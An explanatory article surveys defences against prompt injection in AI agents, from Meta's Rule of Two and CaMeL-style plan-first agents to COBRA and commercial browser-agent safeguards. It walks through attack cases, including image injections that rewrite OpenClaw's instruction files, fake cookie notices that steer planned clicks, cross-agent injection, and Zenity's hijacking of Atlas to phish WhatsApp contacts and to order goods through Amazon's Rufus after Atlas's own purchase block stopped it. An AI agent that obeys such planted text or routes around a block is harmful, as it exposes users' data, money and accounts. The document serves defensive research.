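Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, applies to a whole session instead of labelling individual values. Within a session, an agent may have any two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it or another reliable check should be in place.

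The invoice assistant has all three, because it reads suppliers' documents, has access to the bank account and makes payments. The firm could remove one, for instance by limiting the assistant to reading invoices and listing the amounts due.

A developer can apply the rule before writing any code, and it doesn't depend on labels that could go missing. But it requires supervision for paying a registered supplier just as it does for paying a stranger. It can also be too lenient. The rule would let an assistant with no private data read strangers' messages and rewrite its own settings, unless the developer counted those settings as a sensitive system.

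### When a classifier decides what to trust

FIDES and CaMeL were both tested on text. In *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025) propose a framework that also covers images and combines sanitisation with a provenance record.

The software checks incoming text with a classifier and a set of patterns for known attacks. For an image, it runs OCR, reads the metadata, gives each patch a trust score based on signs of hidden content, and blurs or covers patches with low scores. A shared ledger stores the type, source and trust score of every span of text and every patch. The main model is supposed to attend less to items with low scores. An output checker looks for leaked secrets, policy breaches and heavy influence from low-trust material before releasing an answer or a tool call.

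Syed and colleagues report that the framework detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering, 61% for filtering the model's output and 66% for safety training. Trust leakage, their measure of how much low-trust content influences the answer, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%, compared with 94% for a single VLM.

These figures are weak evidence. The paper doesn't name the test data or give the number of samples, and it reports no false positive rate and no test against an adaptive attack. The influence scores behind trust leakage come from the model's attention patterns or gradients, which a developer can get from an open model but not from OpenAI's service. The paper lists GPT-4o-mini and several open models as possible main models but doesn't identify which one produced the results.

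Another problem with the design is that the ledger's trust score comes from classifiers, whereas its source field comes from the channel through which the data arrived. The blurring and the attention limits depend on the trust score. If a classifier finds nothing wrong with a supplier's polite request to use a new account, the ledger records a high score and the later stages rely on it. The framework therefore has the same weaknesses as detectors, though the paper describes its safety as "provable". A firm could keep the ledger and have its payment gate check only the source field.

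Costa and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own method. A developer might want to change a document's label from U to T after a detector has passed it, and they warn that relying on detectors this way could weaken the guarantee.

### What the OpenClaw demonstration puts at stake

An injection can do lasting damage if it changes the files that control an agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this by simulating the agent program OpenClaw answering messages in a public Discord channel, where strangers could post text and images. The agent's instructions included a rule against obeying outside data, and the software wrapped strangers' messages in further warnings.

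The attacker tried to overwrite one of the files that OpenClaw adds to its instructions at every launch. Text the attacker puts in such a file becomes a standing instruction, such as one that approves commands from a particular web address in advance. The team defined 100 of these writes. An attack counted as a success only if the agent made the exact tool call and posted nothing else that might alert a person.

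Text-only attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker could also send an image, the rates rose to 90% and 100% respectively. The team also sent one of the images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent, which then downloaded and ran a malicious script. This single run shows only that the attack can work outside the simulation, but the defensive prompts clearly failed in the simulated trials.

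A source rule could have blocked the writes by preventing any tool from changing an instruction file while the session contains anything from a person other than the owner. Microsoft gives almost the same rule as an example, in which a file-writing tool is blocked once untrusted content is present. The Discord message and the image both came from a stranger, so the rule would have blocked the call. The attacker's text was meant to make the model treat it as the owner's, but this would not have changed a label based on Discord's record of who posted the message.

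Chen and colleagues didn't test such a rule. It would work only if it covered every way of changing those files, including any tool that runs general commands. The labels would also have to outlast the session. Otherwise, another tool could save a stranger's text to a file, and the agent could load it the next day as trusted. In Costa and colleagues' design, stored data keeps the label of the call that wrote it.

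### When labels block useful work

When text with different labels is combined, the stricter label always applies, so strict labels tend to spread. Microsoft acknowledges that once an untrusted item enters a session, the rest of the session is untrusted unless the developer removes the item. After a stranger posted a joke in the Discord channel, the owner could no longer ask the agent to update its own instructions. One Slack task in the FIDES test failed because the agent looked up a list of channels it didn't need, which lowered the trust level and blocked the next step.

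A firm can limit the spread by starting a new session for each invoice, so that one supplier's text doesn't affect another's payment. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that works out which inputs mattered to an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. If the untrusted inputs did not matter, the new answer can be labelled T.

Another approach is to block fewer combinations. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE, which keeps a graph of the messages and tool results that may have influenced each action. Their main example is a rule that blocks an action $a$ only if three conditions hold:

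$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a)$$

The agent may send a public report that draws on a supplier's document, or send a secret to an outside adviser if no untrusted text influenced the action. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control on AgentDojo and completed substantially more tasks. But this rule would have allowed the OpenClaw writes, because changing a local file sends nothing outside. Narrower rules are more likely to miss dangerous actions, and here the owner would need a second rule that blocks any tainted change to the settings.

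*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) treats outside messages as information that can't authorise an action, and rebuilds affected work instead of only blocking it. Its system completed 1,640 of 2,240 AgentDojo tasks under attack, or 73%, with no successful attacks. On harmless tasks, it completed 88 of 120 securely. The undefended system completed only 9 of those 120, far below what ordinary agents usually achieve on AgentDojo, so the test provides little evidence of how much the defence reduces utility.

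A person can also raise the label of a single value, which *The LLMbda Calculus* calls endorsement. For example, when a supplier changes banks, an employee could phone the supplier on a known number, confirm the new account and mark it as trusted. The software would then accept that account number for payments but still treat the rest of the invoice as untrusted.

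## Planning a task before looking at the screen

CaMeL and FIDES suit agents with named tools such as "send payment", which a policy can block because their effects are known in advance. The firm's browser agent instead clicks at a position on a supplier's portal, and the same click could open a help page or approve a transfer, depending on what the page shows at that moment.

Most screen agents, including the commercial ones, choose each action just after looking at a new screenshot, so an injected instruction reaches the model as it decides what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes out a plan for the whole task before any part of the agent looks at the screen.

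### A planner and a perception model

The design, called CaMeL-NOVA, divides the work between two models, a split that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner receives the user's request and a list of functions, and writes a program in a form of Python. It never receives a screenshot, a web page or the result of any step. The perception model receives screenshots and page code, and answers questions in the program, such as where the search box is, but it can't add code to the program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the perception model's answers in variables.

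CaMeL already divided text tasks this way. Foerster and colleagues left out the policies that check CaMeL's capability labels, because a click has no fixed meaning and so provides little information for a rule to use.

The planner has to write instructions for a screen it has not seen. The browser may be closed, or a cookie notice may cover the page. NOVA, short for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", is the team's method for handling this. The planner writes a separate branch for each situation it predicts might arise, and the program checks which one applies before it clicks or types anything.

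The split could also help with privacy. A firm could rent a strong commercial model as the planner and run the perception model on its own computers, so it would not have to send its suppliers' invoices to an outside provider.

### One browser task from start to finish

One of the benchmark tasks is "Browse the natural products database". It begins on drugs.com, a website about medicines, but the request doesn't mention that. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a plan for it that begins roughly like this, in simplified form:

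```
seen = describe_screen("Is a website open, an empty search page, or the desktop?")
if matches(seen, "A website is open in a browser"):
    click(find("the site's own search box"))
    type("natural products database")
elif matches(seen, "Only the desktop is visible"):
    ... open the browser, then search the web ...
else:
    ... search the web from the address bar ...
```

The first line is the observe step. The perception model describes the screenshot in a few sentences, and the interpreter stores this description under the name "seen".

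To verify, a model compares that description with a statement the planner wrote in advance. It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the program treats OK as true and anything else as false. Here a website is open, so the first statement is true and the interpreter takes the first branch. It skips the other two, although both are complete.

The perception model then supplies the coordinates of the search box, and the interpreter clicks there and types the words. If the model can't find the box, the program tries a second description of it. The program also checks for a cookie notice at three points, using four descriptions of the button that would dismiss it.

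Suppose an advertisement on the page contains an instruction to download a file. The perception model might repeat the instruction in its description, or even try to follow it. But the plan stores the model's answer as text in a variable, and the next line only compares that text with "A website is open in a browser". No line of the plan downloads a file, so the agent doesn't download one.

Foerster and colleagues present this as an example of a good plan, but it also shows how hard it is to plan without seeing the screen. The right link is in a list of drug categories on drugs.com, but the plan has no step for opening that list and mainly looks for three outside databases that GPT-5 had learned about in training. Its last check has no effect because the program marks the task as done whatever the answer.

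### What control-flow integrity guarantees

Control-flow integrity is an older idea from software security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as a guarantee that the agent stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Data that arrives later can determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one.

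CaMeL-NOVA provides this guarantee because the planner finishes before any outside content arrives, and the interpreter runs only what the planner wrote. The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack, so it is the same for small print, skewed text that OCR would miss, and pixel changes that people can't see.

Planning in advance is a weaker defence when an agent works through a screen than when it calls named tools. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, point out that setting the program in advance doesn't determine what a click does. If something on the page misleads the perception model about where a button is, the planned click can land on a different button, and the agent may approve a transfer even though the program ran exactly as written.

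Foerster and colleagues describe what an attacker could still do. An attacker can send the agent to a malicious website with one false answer about something routine, such as a cookie notice. Stealing data is possible only if the plan already reads something and sends something, and the attacker must corrupt both steps. They estimate that diverting a payment takes at least two consistent false answers, one about the recipient field and one about the confirm button. That seems too optimistic for the invoice firm, because one false account number is enough if the plan copies the number from the invoice.

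The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to read a database of job applicants, one to send messages and one to coordinate them. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. This let an instruction planted in the database reach the messaging agent's planner, and that agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

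The proposed remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner reads only the instructions. On a text benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with the remedy. A firm that has one agent read invoices and another pay them would need the same separation.

### How large the plans are

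Foerster and colleagues compared 886 of their plans for screen tasks with 886 from a simpler version without NOVA's guidance, and with 242 CaMeL plans for AgentDojo's text tasks. The table shows averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, simpler version | Screen tasks, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
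| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of a NOVA plan is fallbacks that go unused in any given run, but they are still worth writing. On 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, NOVA completed 58.3% and the simpler version completed 18.3%.

The extra branches also give an attacker more targets, since about 24 of the 40 depend on what a model reports about the environment. Parts of the plan are easy to predict because the planner's instructions contain standard routines for things like cookie notices.

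A firm can inspect a written plan before running it, which it can't do with an agent that decides as it goes. Few employees would read a 213-line program before paying an invoice, but software could check the program for steps the firm forbids.

### How much work the agent completes

The team tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds. This assumes somebody can tell which attempt worked. The table shows the share of tasks completed with the defence on.

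| Perception model | Tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 it had solved without the defence | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 it had solved without the defence | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 it had solved without the defence | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 that the benchmark can check | 15.0% | 22.7% | Not tested |

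The headline claim is that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure, 56.9% for Claude, compares five attempts with the defence to one attempt without it. With one attempt each, the figure is 28.4%. This slightly understates the retained performance, because the unprotected Claude would probably not have solved all 109 tasks a second time either. The team also limited Claude to 15 steps per task, and it scored 37.7% overall without the defence, well below the 58.1% published for 50 steps.

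The other claim is an improvement of up to 19% for smaller open models. This seems to be the relative rise from 24.4% to 29.0% for UI-TARS, which again compares three attempts with one. Both figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark can't check and counts as successes. On the 339 tasks it can check, the agent completed 15.0% in one attempt with the defence and 17.7% in one attempt without it. The protected agent also had a much stronger model doing its planning.

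The success rate rises from 28.4% with one attempt to 56.9% with five. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would reach about 81%. The gap suggests that there are some tasks on which almost every plan fails.

Five attempts are also hard to use in practice. The benchmark can reset the computer between attempts, but a firm can't take back a payment that the first plan sent to the wrong account. Foerster and colleagues suggest writing several plans in parallel and combining them into one.

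The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of perception model. On the same 60 tasks, with five attempts, the three perception models scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other. When the team tried nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the weakest two completed 4. Planning this way used 1.88 times as many tokens as running the unprotected agent.

The team also adapted FIDES, which writes one step at a time. The FIDES planner had to receive the true-or-false answers to choose its next step. Enough of these answers could reveal what is on the page, so the team limited how often the planner could use each one. The adapted version completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

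### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add a step can still try to influence which permitted steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A false visual cue leads the perception model to return a false result, and the interpreter then follows a path the planner wrote for a different situation.

Researchers used a fake cookie notice to redirect an agent that plans its task before looking at the screen. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step that finds and dismisses a cookie notice, so they put a fake one inside an advertisement. The perception model returned its position, the interpreter clicked it, and the agent arrived at the attacker's website. The request to find a cookie notice doesn't specify which page the agent should be on, so the trick also works on pages the agent reaches later.

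In a second demonstration, pixel changes in a banner on drugs.com led UI-TARS to point to a link for one particular drug instead of the natural products list, and to give a plausible reason. As with WebInject, the attacker needs access to the model, which is realistic here because UI-TARS is open. The team reports no success rate for this attack.

They then tested two checks, both of which stop the program if they detect a possible attack. DOM Consistency uses a separate model to check whether the proposed click agrees with the page code. (The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's structured record of what is on the page.) Multi-Modal Consensus uses a model from another company to compare the perception model's answer with the screenshot and the original request.

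| Check | Attack used in the test | Attacks detected | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | Fake notice in a standard image advertisement | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | Fake notice in an advertisement with its own code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

These samples are small, so a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 31% to 83%. The two detection figures also come from different attacks, so they don't show which check is better. The false alarms accumulated over up to five attempts per task, and most were in Chrome, where each check flagged 3 of 8 harmless tasks.

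DOM Consistency works on standard advertisements because the page code labels their frame "Advertisement". But some advertisers can supply their own code, which lets the fake notice replace the label. Multi-Modal Consensus doesn't depend on the label, but the second model did not reliably distinguish a fake cookie notice from a real one. All but one of the false alarms were genuine cookie notices, and the exception was a spreadsheet cell that DOM Consistency flagged as a malicious overlay. The pixel attack got past both checks, even when the team set them to favour security and accepted many false alarms.

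The checks are expensive too. The 17 tasks cost $5.40 without either check and $18.37 with Multi-Modal Consensus.

An easier precaution would be to make all of the planner's requests specific. Some attacks failed because the plan specified a button, and a standard image advertisement can't contain one, so the search found nothing to click. Blocking advertisements would also prevent both demonstrated attacks, but not the same trick in a product listing or a comment.

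### Limits attached to each branch

Later in the year, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduced STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to changes in a patient's medication. Planning in advance provided almost no protection against branch steering attacks. On tasks that suited all the agents, the attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary step-by-step agent and 89.5% of the time against the earlier planner-and-perception design.

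The new system, COBRA, restricts what the program can do instead of trying to judge whether the screen is trustworthy. After writing the program, the planner goes through it again and limits each branch, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may send. It does this before the perception model looks at anything.

COBRA enforces the limits on network traffic because a request often has a fixed meaning, unlike the click that produces it. The request contains an address and usually named fields, such as an amount. A proxy, software that sits between the browser and the internet, compares these with the current branch's limits. If the branch permits a price of $40, the proxy blocks a request for $80, whatever the screen showed. A similar proxy checks calls to named tools.

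If the plan needs a sensitive value that neither the request nor an authorised source provides, COBRA asks the user before it starts. An employee who asks it to pay an invoice would have to supply the account number or name a source for it, such as the supplier register, because COBRA couldn't take the number from text on the invoice.

COBRA blocked every attack in STEER-Bench and kept 97% of the earlier design's performance on harmless tasks. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. The perfect blocking rate deserves some caution, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point, which are the same limits COBRA enforces. The attackers also couldn't adapt to the particular plan. Results on four benchmarks from other teams are more independent. Those benchmarks contained 1,312 attacks, and COBRA blocked all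 1,259 that it was designed to stop.

COBRA's protection depends heavily on whether it has a sitemap, which here means a list of the operations a website offers and the fields each one takes. Without one, the proxy can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. Without sitemaps, COBRA stopped the 5 WASP attacks that involved a different site but none of the 14 that misused the same site. With sitemaps, it stopped all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of a permitted comment, and no rule about fields could catch those.

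Few websites publish such a list. Zingrillo and colleagues built a program that explores a site and drafts one, though a person still has to review the draft. The unedited drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks.

Some values never appear in a request. If a shop's checkout sends only the item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an attacker can fake it. Programs that save files or send email by other routes also bypass both proxies.

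### Whether a task can be planned unseen

People who build screen agents have good reason to doubt this approach, because pages change and a person using an unfamiliar website usually finds the way by looking. Some tasks are impossible to plan without seeing the screen, even in principle. If an employee asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email says, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

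Foerster and colleagues reply that screen work is more predictable than it looks. The number of possible screens is practically unlimited, but only a few kinds of situation are likely at any one step, and the same routines recur across tasks. The rise from 18.3% to 58.3% with NOVA's guidance supports this. However, the team developed that guidance by studying plans that had succeeded on OSWorld, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also concede that the planner must cover far more possibilities when a request is vague, and that OSWorld may require less reacting to events than real work does.

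In a study by Piet and colleagues, six people examined all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged whether somebody could write a complete program for each one in advance. They found none that required a new plan along the way, and 81% needed no AI model once the program was running. But these judgements were not tested in practice, and they assumed that every website offers a complete set of named operations. WebArena's forum offers enough operations for only 33% of its tasks. The study therefore suggests that the logic of web tasks is predictable, but it does not show that what appears on screen is predictable too.

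Tests of working agents are less favourable to planning in advance. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that plans everything in advance with one that decides step by step. The advance planner stopped early more often and reached a final answer less often. The paper recommends advance planning for highly structured sites, such as online shops, where the route to the checkout hardly varies.

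The fairest comparison comes from Zingrillo and colleagues, who gave both kinds of agent the same model and up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5, the step-by-step agent completed 51.0% and COBRA 38.8%. With Kimi K2.5, the figures were 42.1% and 25.5%. COBRA's limits may account for part of the gap, but the team attributes it mainly to screens being hard to anticipate.

Results differ widely between programs, which the averages don't show. With Sonnet 5, success on spreadsheet tasks fell from 74% to 30%, while success on tasks in VS Code, a code editor, rose from 61% to 78%. This may be because spreadsheet tasks depend more on what is already in the cells. A firm using an agent to reconcile accounts in a spreadsheet should expect a larger drop in success than one using it to change settings.

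Zingrillo and colleagues also tried the combined plan that the earlier paper suggested, in which the planner writes five versions of a program and merges them into one with more fallbacks. With GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS reading the screen, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361. For payments, improving the first attempt matters more than improving later retries. The combined plan cost about $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for standard planning with retries.

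### Replacing clicks with named operations

Piet and colleagues want agents to bypass the screen and use a trusted interface for each website, with operations such as "search products" whose effects are known before the program runs. The perception model then no longer has to find buttons, which removes the weakness they identified in planned clicks.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind, Baya. Baya writes a program from the user's request and the list of operations, tests it against invented responses, and only then runs it on the live site. Where a website had no suitable operation, the team wrote one that drives the browser through a fixed series of steps.

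Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. A step-by-step agent with the same operations completed 66.7%, and one that could use only the browser completed 55.1%. With a good interface, planning ahead improved the results. WASP attacks never succeeded against Baya, but they succeeded 16.2% of the time against the agent with the same operations and 25.5% of the time against the browser-only agent. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the other two, respectively.

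Part of its success comes from relaxing the single-plan rule. If the program fails, the planner may revise it up to three times. For each revision, the planner receives the old program and an error message, such as a note that a required field is missing, but nothing else from the site. This is safe only if error messages never include text written by visitors. If a portal's error message quoted a supplier's comment, it would reach the planner as trusted information.

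Baya also doesn't protect the values that pass through a permitted step, so a false account number could still end up in a payment the employee requested. Somebody has to build the interface by hand and keep it up to date. The team did this for four test websites, one of which had 1,028 operations. This work could be worthwhile for a firm that collects most of its invoices from two or three portals, but probably not for one whose suppliers each use a different website.

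## Confirmation prompts and other gates in browser agents

Commercial browser agents do not plan a whole task in advance, so they need other safeguards. Examples include Perplexity's Comet browser, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, Google's Gemini in Chrome, and OpenAI's Atlas browser, which launched in October 2025.

Browser agents act with the user's logins. Since 1995 browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or controlling another, so a malicious page can't normally reach a bank account that is open in another tab. But an agent can read the malicious page and then act in the bank's tab, as a person could. Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI said some attacks on AI browsers are likely to persist. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* reported that the company also advised customers not to use Atlas with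 regulated, confidential or production data.

### What the products block, check and ask

OpenAI planned to shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026 and move to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and browsing features in its desktop app, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp contacts*. Atlas's safeguards are still worth studying because the security company Zenity tested them one at a time. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened browser agent the team had tested.

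Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two checks that rely on models. Trained detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, scan what the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. If a probe detects a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The probe doesn't block anything, so the protection depends on how Claude responds.

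The second check is a classifier that runs just before each action. It compares the proposed step, such as opening a website or typing into a form, with the user's original request and blocks the step if the two don't match. With this classifier, Claude no longer needs the user's approval for every action, though users can go back to approving actions by hand.

After researchers hijacked the Comet agent, Perplexity added a fixed block on access to local files and improved its injection detection, according to BeyondMachines' *AI Agent Vulnerabilities Enable Hijacking in Perplexity Comet Browser*.

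| Product | Fixed limits | Questions to the user | Checks by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | No access to local files or to services on the user's own computer; some blocked pages; no click on the final purchase button | Before sensitive actions, such as sending a message | Looks for malicious pages and injections; checks whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site |
| Claude in Chrome | Company administrators can restrict it to approved sites | Optional approval of actions; Claude may also ask after a probe's warning | Probes scan content; a classifier checks actions |
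| Comet | No access to local files; users can switch the agent off on chosen sites | The password manager 1Password can ask before it fills in a password | Injection detection |

Comparing actions with the request helps when an injection makes the agent do something unrelated. If an employee asks for a summary of an invoice, a payment doesn't match the request. But if the employee asks the agent to pay the invoice, a payment to the attacker's account matches as well as a payment to the supplier would. The classifier would need the supplier register to tell them apart, and with the register, a line of ordinary code could make the check instead.

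### What the companies' own tests measured

Anthropic has published far more injection results than its competitors. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in spring 2026. Anthropic reported tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 had a single score from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. These documents therefore can't show whether Gemini in Chrome resists injection better or worse than Claude.

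The table shows Anthropic's results for browser agents. The November 2025 test used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The 2026 test used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, but Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts they had or whether they adapted their attacks to the safeguards.

| Test | Model | ASR without extra safeguards | ASR with safeguards |
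|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 are the most informative. In November 2025, the improved safeguards cut its attack success rate by more than four-fifths. Against the stronger attacks, the best safeguards from that month cut it by only about a twentieth. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic changed its grading method and the model's settings between the tests, but a firm that had relied on the 1.4% figure would have badly underestimated what skilled attackers could do.

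The newer safeguards did much better on the 2026 test. With updated probes and the action classifier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and Anthropic judged the few successes against Fable 5 to be low-severity. It did not report separate results for the probes and the classifier with these models. DeAction, the academic guard that also compares actions with the user's task, let most attacks through once the attackers adapted, so the Opus 5 result needs to be checked against adaptive attackers too.

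All these rates count only the attacks that the model encountered. They measure the share of attacks that succeeded, which can be much lower than an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. Anthropic gave its 2025 attacker 100 attempts in each environment, so a 1.4% success rate across all attempts could mean that every attack failed in most environments or that one succeeded in many of them.

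Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt against an agent working through a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have had a 99% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

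Newer models have done better on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest agentic safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, an outside security company, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

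The headline about a solution looks premature. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's first browser test, even without the extra safeguards, but 3.8% succeeded when the company switched to stronger attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. These results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

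### Screenshots and page text

Anthropic's browser results don't separate attacks the model read in screenshots from those it read as page text. The nearest thing to a comparison is in the Opus 4.6 results. Attacks on the screen-based agent succeeded up to 78.6% of the time, while attacks on a coding agent, which mostly reads text, failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

The gap between the two Opus agents is a good reason to test a screen agent separately, but it doesn't show that pictures caused it. The agents also had different tasks, tools and surroundings. The coding environment was tightly constrained, and a screen offers many more ways to go wrong. The tests in which models obeyed commands less often in pictures than in typed text changed only the format of the words, so the gap doesn't necessarily contradict them.

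Faint text is a problem whether an agent reads screenshots or page text. Soon after Atlas launched, a user showed it obeying barely legible grey text on a web page, and the news site The Register replicated the result, according to Futurism. The instruction only asked for a harmless phrase and some emojis. Atlas could have read it from the screenshot or from the page's text, and the right defence depends on which. A screenshot filter would need to check low-contrast areas, while a page-text filter would need to compare the text with what the user can see.

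Futurism also quotes Brave, which makes a competing browser, warning that just asking an agent to summarise a Reddit post could be dangerous for someone signed in to a bank. A tool gate that allowed only reading would suit such a request.

### Attacks by outside researchers

Zenity presented a larger study at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Gulf News reports that Zenity found more than 20 security issues in browser agents and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. CTech describes a malicious email that led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with an attacker. In another case, a calendar invitation gave the researchers access to local files and a password manager through Comet.

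These attacks don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's near-zero success rates. Zenity looked for an attack that worked and reported the damage, whereas Anthropic measured how often a set of attacks succeeded. The products may also have changed between the tests. A company's test can only cover the weaknesses its testers thought to include, so an attacker could still succeed by finding one they missed.

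A University of Washington team studied seven browser agents and found that four created ways around the same-origin policy. The team carried out an attack on Atlas in which one website stole information from another on the same page. Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the conditions for similar attacks, but the team did not demonstrate them.

Agents with fewer permissions were generally safer in that study. Firefox AI Mode carried the least risk but also had the fewest capabilities. Some agents mixed information from different websites when they condensed their memories, so they could lose track of which site a stranger's instruction came from. A provenance label would have to survive this step to be useful later.

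The researchers sent their findings to the companies. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and the team described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. (Gifts from Microsoft, which has its own browser agent, paid for part of the research.)

### The purchase that Atlas would not complete

Zenity Labs tried two attacks on Atlas, both starting with a comment under a post on X. In the first, a user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment led the agent to a malicious website, and Atlas then sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts.

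Four of Atlas's safeguards should have prevented this, but each depended on a model's judgement:

- A classifier that looked for malicious pages checked one screenful at a time and missed what the page said as a whole.
- An injection detector worked much less well in Hebrew than in English.
- A classifier for sensitive sites checked whether the user really meant to act on WhatsApp, but only when the agent navigated there, not when it was already on the site.
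- The rule to ask before sending a message was part of the model's instructions, so the attacker's text could claim that the user had already agreed.

OpenAI could improve the first three by checking everything the agent has read, testing in more languages and reviewing every action on a sensitive site, but an attacker might still find wording that gets through. The fourth needs software outside the model to hold the message until the user clicks, so that nothing written on a web page can count as consent.

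In the second attack, Atlas went to Amazon, put a tablet in the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it did not click the final purchase button. The researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this and concluded that a fixed rule in Atlas's code blocked the click, regardless of the model's output.

They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. The researchers didn't need to inject anything into Rufus, because the request came from the customer's own logged-in account and looked like any other order.

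Atlas's block covered one button, but the purchase could also be made through Amazon's agent. The connected CaMeL agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested had the same weakness, because the messaging agent treated another agent's request as its user's. In both cases, the second agent had no record that a stranger's text had influenced the request. Labelling Atlas's request as untrusted would have helped only if Amazon's agent could read the label and had a rule for it.

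A stricter limit inside the browser could have prevented this purchase. The user had only asked for a newsletter, so the agent had no reason to visit Amazon. COBRA, the system that sets limits before it looks at the screen, could have restricted the agent to the sites the task needed. An administrator's list of approved sites would also have worked, unless it included Amazon because the firm bought office supplies there.

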